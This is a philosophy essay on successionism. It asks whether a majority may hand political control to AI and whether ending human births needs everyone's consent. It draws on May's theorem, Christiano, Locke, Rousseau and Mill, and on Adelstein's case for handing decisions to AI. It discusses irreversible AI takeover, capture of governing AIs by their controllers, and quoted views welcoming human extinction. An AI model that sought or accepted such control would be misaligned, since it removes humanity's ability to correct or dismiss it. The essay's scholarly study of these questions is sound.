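# Giving AI control and ending the human lineage: what consent does each require?

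## What exactly would people be agreeing to?

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to take humanity's place. Its supporters include AI researchers, entrepreneurs and some philosophers, and their proposals often combine two decisions. The first is to hand over control, which means giving AI systems the final say over government, the economy or both, while humans go on living and having children. The second is to end the human lineage, which means causing human births to stop permanently, whether or not anyone now alive dies as a result.

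If everyone on Earth voted separately on whether AI should govern and whether human births should end, a person could support one proposal and oppose the other. Someone who has given up on politicians but wants grandchildren could vote for AI government and against ending births. Someone who thinks life holds too much suffering to inflict on a new person could vote to end births, but reject AI government because they distrust machines.

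| Should AI govern? | Should human births stop? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Humans rule and continue |
| Yes | No | AI rules and humans continue |
| No | Yes | Humans rule but have no successors |
| Yes | Yes | AI rules and humans end |

Each row has supporters, or people close to supporting it. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, the former congressman Brad Carson argued for a future in which AI is "just a tool for us", which is a no on both ballots. Sigal Samuel reported his remarks in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The essayist Matthew Adelstein's case for handing decisions to AI bears on the control ballot. The row for human rule without successors includes views that predate AI, since some people already wanted the species to end. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres mentions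 pessimists who think nonexistence preferable to existence, and radical environmentalists who want the species gone because it is destroying the biosphere. Derek Parfit's thought experiment about thousand-year lives also belongs in this row. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes a double yes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, who wrote in 2017 that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and spend the resources on AIs with better lives.

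### What each ballot covers

"Should AI govern?" involves several decisions, including whether to give AI political control and whether to give it economic control. Political control is the power to make and enforce law, command the police and the army, and settle disputes. Economic control is the power to decide what gets made, who gets hired and where investment goes. A country could keep an elected parliament while AI-run firms did nearly all the work, or it could put an AI in charge of the ministries while people ran the shops and factories. In either case, control belongs to whoever has the final say, so a minister who takes an AI's advice but remains free to ignore it has not given up any control.

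What people would be agreeing to also depends on whether they could take the power back. A transfer of power is revocable if those who made it can still undo it in practice as well as in law. Suppose a constitution lets parliament dismiss the governing AI by a simple vote, but the AI also runs the power stations, the payroll and the army, and no human has done those jobs for thirty years. The vote would still be legal, but it might have no effect. So a voter who ticks yes on the control ballot could be agreeing to a trial of AI rule or to permanent AI rule.

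The ballot on ending births also leaves unclear whether people would be agreeing only to an end to births or also to the killing of living people. Killing everyone would end births, but births could also stop without physical harm to anyone. Everyone now alive could then live out a full life, with the last of them dying more than a century from now. How births stop matters too. Nothing would be imposed on anyone if each person separately decided against having children, but if some people still wanted children, somebody would have to stop them by law or by sterilization.

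### Which decision do successionists have in mind?

Carson was a guest at the New York event, which Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organized around the idea of a "worthy successor". Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed with him. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

Faggella had defined the worthy successor at an earlier symposium in San Francisco. According to an excerpt from Wired that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, it would be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly prefer that it, not humanity, "determine the future path of life itself." Taken literally, people who agreed to this would be consenting only to AI control, because an AI could determine the future path of life while humans continued to have children.

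Faggella's other remarks go further, but it is unclear how much further. Vox reported that in the New York talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch carrying it, and said AI might be a better carrier that could spread the flame much more widely. This metaphor doesn't imply an end to human births, since a torch can light another and keep burning. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as Shiller's that humans would use up resources from which AIs could get more value. The podcast page for Faggella's interview *Martin Rees* promises hard questions about "what's after man", which sounds like an end to the lineage. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats Faggella's remark to the Wall Street Journal that the seat of "all moral value and volition" will not stay human until the end of the universe. Value and volition are also separate matters, since beings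 such as children can matter a great deal without being the ones who decide.

Press coverage tends to treat giving AI control and ending the human lineage as one question. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* described the San Francisco party as an exercise in imagining that humanity "hands over power, or perhaps bequeaths existence entirely" to a superhuman intelligence. The first would be a change of government, and the second would be the end of the species. Vox summed up the successionist position as handing the world to AI even if humans go extinct as a result, which makes extinction a result that successionists would accept, whereas for Shiller it is part of the plan. That difference would probably matter little to somebody who wanted children and couldn't have them.

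Some attendees were blunter than their host. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if humans didn't survive, because AIs learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. A biologist preferred to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, adding that only a select group of humans would make it through. That plan would give AI control and end some people's lineages but not others', without specifying who would choose.

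Matthew Barnett, who argues for speeding up AI development, separates the questions more clearly. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that extinction would wipe out a future of more than 10^23 human lives, so even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs saving billions of people through faster technology. Barnett replies that this argument works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid might leave a dead planet, but AIs that destroyed humanity would survive and could build a civilization of their own. He also rejects the idea that only biological minds can have moral value. On his account, replacement would still be "an absolute disaster" for the eight billion people alive, but the disaster would be confined to them.

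For Barnett, then, the harm is the killing. On his view, an end to births that killed nobody would do little harm, except to living people who wanted children. He also weighs the risk of extinction against the deaths that would occur while AI was delayed. He would accept a year's delay to lower the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one, because nearly a billion people would die of disease and old age in the meantime. One person's refusal carries no special weight in that calculation, so the essay doesn't support a veto. It is evidence, though, that a person can welcome powerful AI and still think extinction terrible.

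In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery gives a reason to vote against ending births. She grants that a definition of moral value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify. Her objection is a preference for her own kind, which she compares to preferring her family over strangers with similar traits. She would not choose to "sterilize or kill" her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. By naming sterilization alongside killing, she treats an end to births as something to refuse even when nobody dies. She makes the same point with a fable in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, the llamas become clever and good, and then they peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. A successionist can reply that a preference, however deep, doesn't make the alternative wrong. That is true, but a theory of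 consent has to start from what people would refuse, and they can refuse without first proving that the alternative is wrong.

### "Humanity" and "extinction"

A ballot that asked whether humanity should go extinct, rather than asking about births, would need to define "humanity" and "extinct". Philosophers disagree about what both words mean, and the same voter could answer yes under one definition and no under another.

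In the biological sense, humanity is the species Homo sapiens, and it goes extinct when its last member dies. Finneron-Burns thinks this misses much of what people care about, and offers three cases in which the species survives but many people would say that humanity was over. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive but can't rebuild the population. In the second, everyone loses the ability to reason because of a virus or, more slowly, through dependence on technology. In the third, every human leads a wretched life.

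Because of cases like these, some writers define humanity by what it can do. Bostrom uses the word to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord, who writes on existential risk, would extend it to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Conscious AIs could then count as humanity, and so could uploads, which are minds transferred from a brain to a computer. A voter who used the word this way could sincerely declare that humanity must never go extinct and then vote to stop human births. Torres complains about this, and calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker defines the terms.

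Finneron-Burns settles on a mixed definition of humanity that combines human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity would be extinct if AIs replaced humans, even if the AIs could do everything humans do. The case for including bodies draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe who writes symphonies, but people feel a kinship with their own kind, and that can be reason enough for them to care.

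AI descendants could continue the human lineage in Bostrom's sense. That sense has some merit, since people already pass on a good deal to children who don't share their genes. But a question about consent must specify what people are consenting to. Someone who refuses to let human births end is refusing something definite, and calling an AI a grandchild doesn't address that refusal. From here on, therefore, "the human lineage" has its biological sense, in which it continues for as long as members of Homo sapiens go on having children. This definition doesn't settle whether AIs matter as much as people, or whether the loss of the species would be bad. Under it, even a witless or miserable population would still be continuing the lineage, so those outcomes are counted among the risks of handing over control.

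The definition doesn't clearly settle every case. Panickssery accepts very gradual change, provided that each generation comes from the one before and endorses the change. She is unsure about editing herself, gene by gene, into something like her own remote descendant, but is inclined to say yes. At some point in such a process the species name would stop applying, though no generation would have lost the chance to have children. A reader who replied to her raised the more troubling possibility that most people, after reflection, might come to regard deliberately having an unenhanced child as a form of child abuse. That majority might well forbid it. The lineage would continue because births would, but some parents would have been unable to have the children they wanted.

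"Extinction" is also ambiguous between what Torres calls Going Extinct and Being Extinct. Going Extinct is the process, including whatever suffering and early death it involves. Being Extinct is the state that follows, in which there are no people. Two people can agree that a pandemic that killed everyone would be bad but disagree about why, because one counts only the deaths and the other also counts everyone who would never exist. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years.

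Living people can consent to a process that happens to them, and if it is painless and they all accept it, somebody who worries only about Going Extinct may have little left to object to. But nobody can consent to Being Extinct on behalf of the 500 trillion. The field is deeply divided over whether people who never exist have any complaint to make, and a vote among the living can't resolve that dispute.

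### Who would have to agree?

Consent is permission, given freely and with an understanding of what is being permitted, for something others would otherwise have no right to do. A signature given at gunpoint isn't consent, and neither is a signature on a document the signer couldn't read. A waiver releases others from a duty they owe to the person who makes it. A patient who agrees to an operation waives their own claim against being cut open, but can't waive another patient's.

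The AI company researcher in New York who said of humanity's disappearance, "I'm okay with it," can likewise waive only their own rights.

Under majority rule, an option chosen by more than half the voters binds everyone, including those who voted against it. The losers haven't consented to the result, so any justification for binding them has to rest on something other than their agreement. If all eight billion people on Earth voted, a majority would be a little over four billion. Unanimity requires everyone to agree, which gives each person a veto, the power to block a decision by refusing.

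A veto lets one person stop a change but gives nobody the power to force one, so someone who wants human births to end can't use it to make others stop having children. Newborns and some adults can't consent to anything, so a strict unanimity rule would always block a ballot on ending human births unless someone else could answer for them.

The two-threshold view assigns majority rule to one ballot and unanimity to the other. A majority may authorize a handover of control, but ending the human lineage needs each person's agreement. Its appeal owes a lot to two American philosophers. Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a right can defeat an appeal to the general welfare or to what most people prefer. Robert Nozick described them as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing the number of rights violations. Neither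 was writing about AI succession, and the view is a composite whose steps come from different places. Spelled out, it needs at least these premises:

1. A handover of control and an end to the human lineage are separate decisions, and people can make either one without the other.
2. A majority, voting fairly, may authorize a handover of control although a minority objects.
3. The majority has this authority even when nobody could later revoke the handover.
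4. Every person has some rights that neither the wishes of a majority nor the general good can override.
5. Ending the human lineage would violate a right of this kind in anyone who had not agreed to it, and a handover of control would not.
6. Only the person who holds such a right can waive it.
7. The decisions stay separate once AI has power, so that each person's veto over ending the lineage still works in practice.

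Some of these premises are easier to give up than others. Without premise 3, a more modest version of the argument still holds, in which a majority may hand over power only on terms it can reverse. Premise 5 is the hardest to defend, because it needs a single account of rights that protects the continuation of the species but not self-government. Anyone who thinks a say in government is a right no majority can remove will want a veto on the control ballot as well. Others may doubt that any individual has a claim on whether the species continues, and they will see no ground for a veto on the births ballot beyond each person's right not to be killed or sterilized.

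The premises also make everyone's agreement necessary for ending the lineage, but not sufficient. A person could accept all seven premises and still think it wrong to end the lineage even if all eight billion people freely agreed.

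## On what grounds could a majority hand political control to AI?

People who disagree about whether to trust an AI doctor can each decide for themselves. They can't do that with an AI judge, because a court that binds only the people who chose it can't settle their disputes with anyone else. Taxes, police and armies work the same way. Whoever governs a country also governs the people who voted for somebody else, so its people have to make a single choice that applies to everyone.

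This is why an individual veto looks unattractive in the vote on AI control. If everyone on Earth voted on AI government and all but one person approved, a unanimity rule would keep human politicians in office against the wishes of about eight billion people. That one person would have chosen everyone's government, whereas a patient who vetoes an operation leaves other patients free to have theirs.

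One argument for democracy nevertheless lends support to giving each person a veto. The argument is that people should be masters of their own lives, so each should have an equal share of control over the laws they live under. But anyone who loses a vote lives under a law that others imposed. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff concluded that people govern themselves only when they all agree. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* points out, people need political procedures largely because they disagree.

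James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who founded the economic study of voting rules, argued that the closer a rule comes to unanimity, the less each person risks a decision they oppose, but the longer everyone spends bargaining. A self-interested person would therefore choose something in between, perhaps close to a simple majority. Douglas Rae added that if a person is equally likely to favour either side of any question, majority rule gives them the best chance of getting their way over the long run. His result assumes that nobody especially favours the status quo. That assumption may be roughly true for tax rates, but many people would fear a bad AI government more than they hoped for a good one.

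### May's theorem

Majority rule also has a mathematical defence. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

- **Decisiveness.** Every possible set of votes produces exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- **Equal voters.** If two people swap ballots, the result stays the same.
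- **Equal options.** If every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too.
- **Responsiveness.** If an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

Three voters are enough to show how the proof works. Suppose Ana votes for AI government, Ben votes against it and Chloe abstains. If Ana and Ben switched sides, the result would have to flip, because the rule treats the options equally. But it would also have to stay the same, because the rule treats the voters equally and there would still be one vote each way and one abstention. The result must therefore be a tie. If Chloe then votes in favour, responsiveness breaks the tie in favour of AI government, so two votes beat one. *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009) extends this reasoning to any number of voters by widening the lead one step at a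 time.

A unanimity rule fails one of May's conditions, and which one depends on what happens when people disagree. If disagreement counts as a tie, the rule isn't responsive, because Chloe's switch to yes leaves the tie in place. If the existing government carries on instead, as it would in practice, the rule treats the options unequally, because Ben alone can keep human government but Ana alone can't bring in AI government. A two-thirds rule also treats the options unequally, but less so.

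Someone might want the voting rule to favor keeping human government. Many constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws, and a person who thinks the burden of proof lies on whoever would replace human government will reject May's third condition, at least for this ballot. The theorem gives that person no reason to accept the condition.

May's theorem doesn't settle which questions a group may put to a vote. Ana and Ben could decide, by two votes to one, that Chloe must give Ana a kidney. The vote would meet all four of May's conditions, but it would give them no right to the kidney. Showing that a majority may hand political control to AI therefore takes a separate argument that control of the government is more like a tax rate, which a majority may set, than like Chloe's kidney.

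The theorem also assumes that the list of voters is already settled. If one country put an AI in command of its army, its neighbours would have an obvious interest in the decision. Some philosophers think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which would turn a national vote on AI government into something close to a world vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about this principle, partly because "having a say" might mean no more than a fair chance to negotiate.

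A last limit is that May's result covers only two options, and a ballot on AI government could easily have three. Suppose the choices are human government, a trial of AI government, and permanent AI government:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Human | Trial | Permanent |
| Ben | Trial | Permanent | Human |
| Chloe | Permanent | Human | Trial |

Chloe ranks the trial last because she thinks it would bring all the upheaval and none of the stability. Two of the three voters prefer human government to a trial, two prefer a trial to permanent AI government, and two prefer permanent AI government to human government, so every option loses to another. If the group votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining option, whoever picks the first pair determines the result. A government that wanted permanent AI rule might therefore get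 it by choosing the order of the votes, without breaking any rule about how to count them.

### An equal say

One argument that control is a fit subject for a vote starts from disagreement over how people should arrange their shared lives. In Peter Singer's version, people who insist on different arrangements are each in effect claiming to be dictator. They can't all be dictator, and an equal vote is a compromise in which everyone gives up the same amount. Jeremy Waldron, who stresses that people disagree about rights as well as policies, defends a similar view.

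Thomas Christiano has developed the idea furthest. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano 2011) summarizes his argument, which starts from the premise that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about what this requires in practice. They also tend to understand their own interests better than other people's, so even a well-meaning ruler will make mistakes that favor the ruler. Nobody can safely take another person's word that they are being treated fairly. Each person therefore needs to be able to see that society treats them as an equal, which Christiano calls public equality. Everyone can see that they have an equal vote. The losers may think the decision foolish or unjust, but they know that their opinion counted as much as anyone else's. If they defy the result, they claim a superior right to decide how everybody lives.

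The best support for the first half of the two-threshold view, that a majority can hand political control to AI, is probably that majority rule gives each person's judgment equal weight. Suppose 60 percent of a country wants an AI to run the ministries and 40 percent does not. Each side thinks the other is making a terrible mistake, and neither can prove it. Letting the 40 percent win would give their judgment more weight, and the only argument for doing that is that the present arrangement is already in place.

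Letting a majority choose an undemocratic government has some precedent. John Locke thought that a people could set up a monarchy by majority vote. Some current philosophers, among them Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, hold that a political community's right to determine its own affairs includes the right to adopt undemocratic institutions. If a people may choose a king, it is hard to see why they may not choose an AI, although whether they may do so permanently is a separate question.

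Christiano sets a limit on majority authority that makes the more ambitious kinds of handover harder to justify. He argues that a democratic majority loses its authority when it knowingly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, because it had that authority only by treating people as equals. On his view, the majority's wishes then have no weight at all, rather than being outweighed by the victims' rights. He gives the example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision carried some weight, the wishes of millions would surely count for more than one person's ballot, yet most people would think that a court should strike the law down. The majority loses its authority only over that law, however, and may go on passing others, as Ten (2011) explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*.

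Some handovers fall easily within this limit. If a parliament put an AI in charge of the ministries but kept holding elections and could still dismiss the AI, every citizen would have the same say as before. A law that took the vote away from people who opposed AI government would plainly exceed it.

A law that abolished elections for everybody is harder to judge. It would rank no citizen below any other, but public equality requires an equal say, and nobody has a say without votes. Ten reports that Christiano rejects dictatorship even where it satisfies every group's basic interests, which would seem to rule out an AI dictatorship with the same results. A supporter of AI government could answer that dictatorship insults people by setting a fellow citizen over them, and an AI is not a fellow citizen. I think this answer would have some force if the AI answered to no one. But if its manufacturer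 could rewrite it, the manufacturer's owners would be set over everybody else.

Christiano's case is also clearest when people have roughly equal stakes in the outcome, and here they may not. A civil servant whose job would vanish has more to lose than a pensioner, and a shareholder in the company that supplies the AI has much to gain. Some groups might also lose every vote for generations, such as people who reject machine rule on religious grounds. Christiano accepts that a democracy has less authority over such a group, and he adds that every group's interests must be met to some minimum standard. Ten objects that migrants and prisoners can fare worse than a permanent minority, so they should get the same protection. But the more groups the standard protects, the more a democracy's authority depends on its results rather than on the fairness of the vote.

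### Adelstein's case for better decisions

If only results mattered, an AI that governed well enough might not need a vote. Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, comes close to this position in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). He argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He expects them to become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He wants them to be "reflective", meaning that they should change their values when they encounter a good moral argument.

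Adelstein's argument depends heavily on how much he thinks is at stake. He guesses, without a calculation, that a future in which humans muddle through as usual would have less than a tenth of the value of one that followed a sensible compromise between moral theories. The compromise future would have less than a tenth of the value of one that followed the correct morality, if there is such a thing. On these figures, muddling through would achieve under 1 percent of the possible value, and almost any loss of voting rights would be worth accepting to do better.

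Adelstein has several answers to the charge that a handover would disenfranchise people. One is that voters already hand over power when they elect representatives to decide for them. Forethought's summary of a podcast interview with him mentions an elected "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model. The comparison is fair as long as voters can remove the AI at the next election. Adelstein partly allows for this by saying that an early handover should ideally be reversible, through a legal process something like a constitutional convention.

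Another answer is to give AIs the vote. Adelstein thinks that conscious digital minds may one day vastly outnumber humans, and he cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom of a quadrillion for every human. If those minds deserve political rights, then under ordinary liberal principles they would make nearly every decision, and humans could prevent this only by disenfranchising them. The AIs would win normal elections, so no separate ballot on AI government would be needed. The reasoning is sound if such minds exist and each deserves one vote, but both are large assumptions. It also shows how much depends on the list of voters, which May took for granted, because a majority of today's electorate could make itself a tiny minority by admitting new members.

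His most radical answer is that democratic participation may be worth having only for the decisions it produces. He points out that adults don't let children vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should help choose which treatments to develop. The philosopher Richard Arneson has given this view a firmer basis. He argues that political power is power over other people, and that it can be justified only by protecting their rights or interests. Christiano would reply that people disagree about what their interests are, and that they need a say because no ruler can be trusted to know. Adelstein's AIs are supposed to be free of the bias that makes human rulers untrustworthy, but citizens would still need to be able to see that the AIs were free of it.

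Adelstein wouldn't hand power to current systems. He wants strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, and evidence, perhaps from a survey of professional philosophers, that they are good at moral philosophy. They should have stable preferences but be willing to revise their values, and be intelligent enough for the decisions they take on. They should also prove themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then go through a period in which humans make the big decisions in consultation with them.

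The test of moral philosophy is the weakest of these, because philosophers disagree about the hardest questions and so have no agreed answers to check an AI's against. One of Adelstein's suggestions is to train AIs in different ways and look for points on which they converge. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubted that AIs could evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan requires.

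Adelstein also proposes a compromise in which humans would keep "unfettered control over the solar system", along with a large share of other resources, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. He thinks most people care mainly about what happens near Earth and would give up distant galaxies without much regret. Taken at face value, this compromise hardly hands over political control, because everyone now alive lives in the solar system, where humans would still make the laws and command the armies. A majority might agree to it far more readily than to an AI government, but their agreement would do little to show that they could authorize an AI government over a dissenting neighbour.

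### Capture and disenfranchisement

Readers who commented on Forethought's newsletter worried most about whoever controls the AIs. One pointed out that companies and states can rewrite an AI's whole character, which nobody can do to a human politician. If AIs had votes, the powerful could create huge numbers of them to vote as instructed. Adelstein answered that AIs controlled by a giant corporation wouldn't be virtuous, so they wouldn't be the kind he wants in charge. The reader replied that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait for them to take office, and then change them.

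The reader's argument is stronger than Adelstein's, because Adelstein's conditions test the AIs before the handover and the danger comes afterwards. His article proposes some safeguards, including an international project to build the governing AIs and a rule that models from rival companies must agree on a plan. The same reader objected that a conspiracy would need to corrupt only a handful of developers. Anyone who captured a governing AI would control every institution it ran, whereas a corrupt politician controls one office. This outcome would also be wrong under Christiano's principle, since the citizens' votes would no longer give them an equal say with the people who controlled the AI.

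The replies on disenfranchisement were more divided. One reader distinguished control over one's own life from control over society, and said that most people have very little control over society now and might live more freely under a benevolent AI emperor. The reader also doubted that humans would notice much difference between an AI despot and an electorate that was 99 percent digital. Another reader answered that one person's influence is close to zero in any large democracy, so what matters is how well it governs.

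By one widely accepted estimate, a voter has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. But a vote also gives a person equal status. Someone barred from voting loses almost no power over the result but still has good reason to feel insulted, because theirs is the only opinion that doesn't officially count. Christiano used the example of the single citizen to make this point. The example doesn't prove that equal status is worth more than good government, but an account of voting that considers only influence leaves equal status out.

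### Does the argument need a vote?

Adelstein's argument is about the quality of decisions, so if it is sound, it holds whether or not a majority agrees. He compares a human veto over a wise AI to a novice's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. A majority of novices would do no better than one. He also expects people to resist the AIs' most important advice, for instance on the suffering of wild animals, and he counts this as a reason not to leave the decision to them. So his argument can't easily support the first half of the two-threshold view, which depends on the majority's agreement.

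A supporter could argue that a majority vote for AI government is evidence that AI would govern well. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they vote sincerely and independently, a large majority is almost certain to be right. But independence is already doubtful in ordinary elections, where people persuade one another and follow parties. It would be more doubtful if millions of voters had asked the same few AI models how to vote.

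Adelstein describes ways people might come to agree. Rival factions could each accept AI rule because each expects the AI to side with it, or better advice from AI could convince people of how often they go wrong. The first kind of agreement would be fragile, since at most one faction can be right that the AI will side with it.

Public statements about AI have mostly opposed handing it control. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a halt to the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, and made strong public buy-in one of the conditions for lifting it. That would give the public a say over whether to build such a system, which is a separate question from whether to obey it. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and separately the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must keep control of AI. Taken strictly, their position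 rules out a handover even if most people want one, so anyone who holds it must explain why the majority isn't entitled to make this decision.

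## Can a majority give up self-government for good?

One possible reason is that a majority's right to choose who governs does not include a right to end elections. Voters who elect a bad government can usually remove it a few years later. If they vote to hold no more elections, they lose that chance, and so do the people who voted against the change and everyone born afterwards.

In 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that if one man could make himself another's slave, a whole people could subject itself to a king. John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and John Stuart Mill all denied that a man could make himself a slave, but they gave different reasons, which would exclude different kinds of AI rule.

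### Locke's permanent ruler

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* traces political authority to a unanimous agreement. Each person consents to join a community, and by joining accepts that the majority will decide from then on. Locke thought no other rule could work. If every decision had to be unanimous, he argued, a large community would break up as soon as it formed, because illness, business and disagreement would always prevent unanimity.

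In section 132 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke says the majority may then keep the power to make laws, or give it to a few people, to one person, or to one person and his heirs. It can give the power away for life or only for a fixed period. Near the end of the book, he adds that a people who set up a legislature to continue for ever have given up their political power and can't take it back while that government lasts. Someone arguing for permanent AI rule could cite both passages as strong support.

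But Locke restricts who may transfer the power and how much of it they may transfer. In section 141 he argues that a legislature can't hand lawmaking to anyone else, because the people only delegated that power to it. A parliament therefore couldn't make an AI the lawmaker by an act, though the people might still do so in a referendum. Locke limits the people too. In section 23 he argues that nobody can enslave himself, because nobody can give away more power than he has, and nobody has the right to destroy his own life. For the same reason, a people can't give a ruler arbitrary power over their lives. Whoever they appoint must govern by settled, published laws and for the public good.

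The argument about slavery depends on Locke's belief that God forbids people to abandon their own preservation. Someone who thinks people may end their own lives has no reason to accept it. Locke's other argument, that rulers hold power in trust and forfeit it if they turn it against the people, doesn't depend on that belief. It allows a people to appoint a ruler with no end date, provided the ruler keeps to the terms of the trust.

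Locke says that no judge on earth can decide whether the ruler has kept to the terms of the trust, so the people must judge for themselves and, if necessary, fight. He wrote that telling people they may replace their government once they are in chains is "rather Mockery than Relief", and so they have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. He also denied that any society could surrender the means of its own preservation to another's absolute will. If an AI commanded the army and ran the power stations, it could break every term of the trust and nobody could stop or remove it. On Locke's account, therefore, a majority can appoint a permanent ruler, but not one that it could never remove.

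### Promising to obey

Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people can't give up self-government at all, because it can transfer its power to someone else but not its will. A people can agree with what its ruler wants today, but it can't yet agree with what the ruler will want tomorrow, because it doesn't know what that will be. In his view, a people that simply promises to obey has acquired a master and is no longer a people.

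Rousseau thought citizens could pass a law setting up a monarchy to run the administration. He took their silence as consent to the ruler's commands, as long as they remained free to oppose them. An AI could run the ministries on those terms, but it couldn't make the final decision on what the law should be.

This argument would also rule out ordinary promises. Soldiers promise to follow orders they haven't heard, and companies agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling before they have anything to dispute. Rousseau also denied that anyone could represent the sovereign people, which would make every elected parliament illegitimate, as well as rule by AI. The soldiers' and companies' promises differ from the one made by Rousseau's obedient people because they have limits and eventually expire.

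Rousseau's point about minorities is harder to answer. He asked what right a hundred men who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who don't. Majority rule needs an earlier agreement to accept it, and that agreement may not cover every decision. Someone who agrees to be outvoted on taxes hasn't obviously agreed to be outvoted on whether to end voting. Robert Nozick later raised a related worry, that unlimited majority rule makes each person partly the property of everyone else.

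Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Society normally lets people make their own bargains, even bad ones, out of respect for their freedom. But a man who sells himself gives up all his future freedom, so respect for his freedom is no reason to hold him to the sale. Mill wrote that nobody can claim to be "free not to be free". He also doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should leave people no liberty at all to withdraw.

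Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery applies only partly to a people giving up self-government. A slave loses control of nearly everything, whereas someone who loses the vote may still choose a job, a religion and a spouse. Plenty of people have led fairly free lives under kings. The case against giving up self-government is weaker than Mill's in that respect, but it is stronger in another. The man in Mill's example sells only himself, while a majority that gives up self-government also gives up the minority's share, which isn't the majority's to give.

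Mill's reasoning would count against enforcing even a unanimous yes vote on people who had since changed their minds, but not against the vote itself, or against AI rule for as long as people still wanted it. Mill did object to kindly despots in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), because he thought their subjects would become passive with no public business to think about. Yet he accepted a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided that the dictator used the power to remove obstacles to the nation's freedom.

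### Why losers accept defeat

The political scientist Adam Przeworski described democracy, in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), as a system in which parties lose elections. He argued that the losers accept defeat, when they could call out the army or take to the streets, because they expect to have another chance. A party that can never win again has much less to lose by wrecking the system than one that might win in four years.

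A vote for permanent AI rule could not be reversed at a later vote, which weakens some of the usual arguments for majority rule. Douglas Rae argued that majority rule gives people the best prospect of getting their way over many votes, but this vote would be the last. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock thought that people should demand wider agreement when a decision could hurt them badly. A mistake that lasts for centuries can hurt people more than one that lasts until the next election, so by their reasoning a permanent handover should need much more than 51 percent support.

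Reversibility also matters to people who expect AI to govern well. Suppose voters see a 70 percent chance that AI rule would make life better by 10 points a year on some scale, and a 30 percent chance that it would make life worse by 20 points a year. Over a century, a permanent handover has an expected value of 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 2,000, or 100 points. If voters can recognize a bad AI after a year and dismiss it, the expected value rises to 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 20, or 694 points.

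Voters might also dismiss a good AI by mistake, but on these figures they would have to do so about 86 percent of the time before a permanent handover became the better choice. This result depends heavily on how confident people are at the start. If they put the chance of a good AI at 99 percent, a permanent handover is better once the risk of a mistaken dismissal passes about 2 percent. So people who are nearly certain the AI is good, and who distrust voters' judgment, have a coherent reason to want an irreversible handover. They have less reason to impose it on neighbors who put the chance at 70 percent or 10 percent.

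### People born afterwards

Children born under a permanent AI government would never have voted for it. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Locke's view that a man "cannot by any Compact whatsoever, bind his children or Posterity." Rousseau agreed, arguing that a father may make arrangements for his children's welfare while they are young but may not give away their liberty. He concluded that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be arbitrary.

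Thomas Jefferson tried to turn this idea into a rule. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that more than half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, so he proposed that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. Madison replied that this would leave property and government in constant doubt. He added that earlier generations also do things that benefit later ones, such as borrowing to pay for a war of independence, and that people who let an old law stand could fairly count as accepting it.

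Madison was right that everyone is born under laws they didn't choose, and a theory that made all those laws illegitimate would be useless. But his argument that silence implies acceptance holds only where people can change the law. A twenty-year-old American never agreed to the Constitution but can campaign to amend it. Someone born under irrevocable AI rule would have no such option, so we couldn't infer from their silence whether they accepted it.

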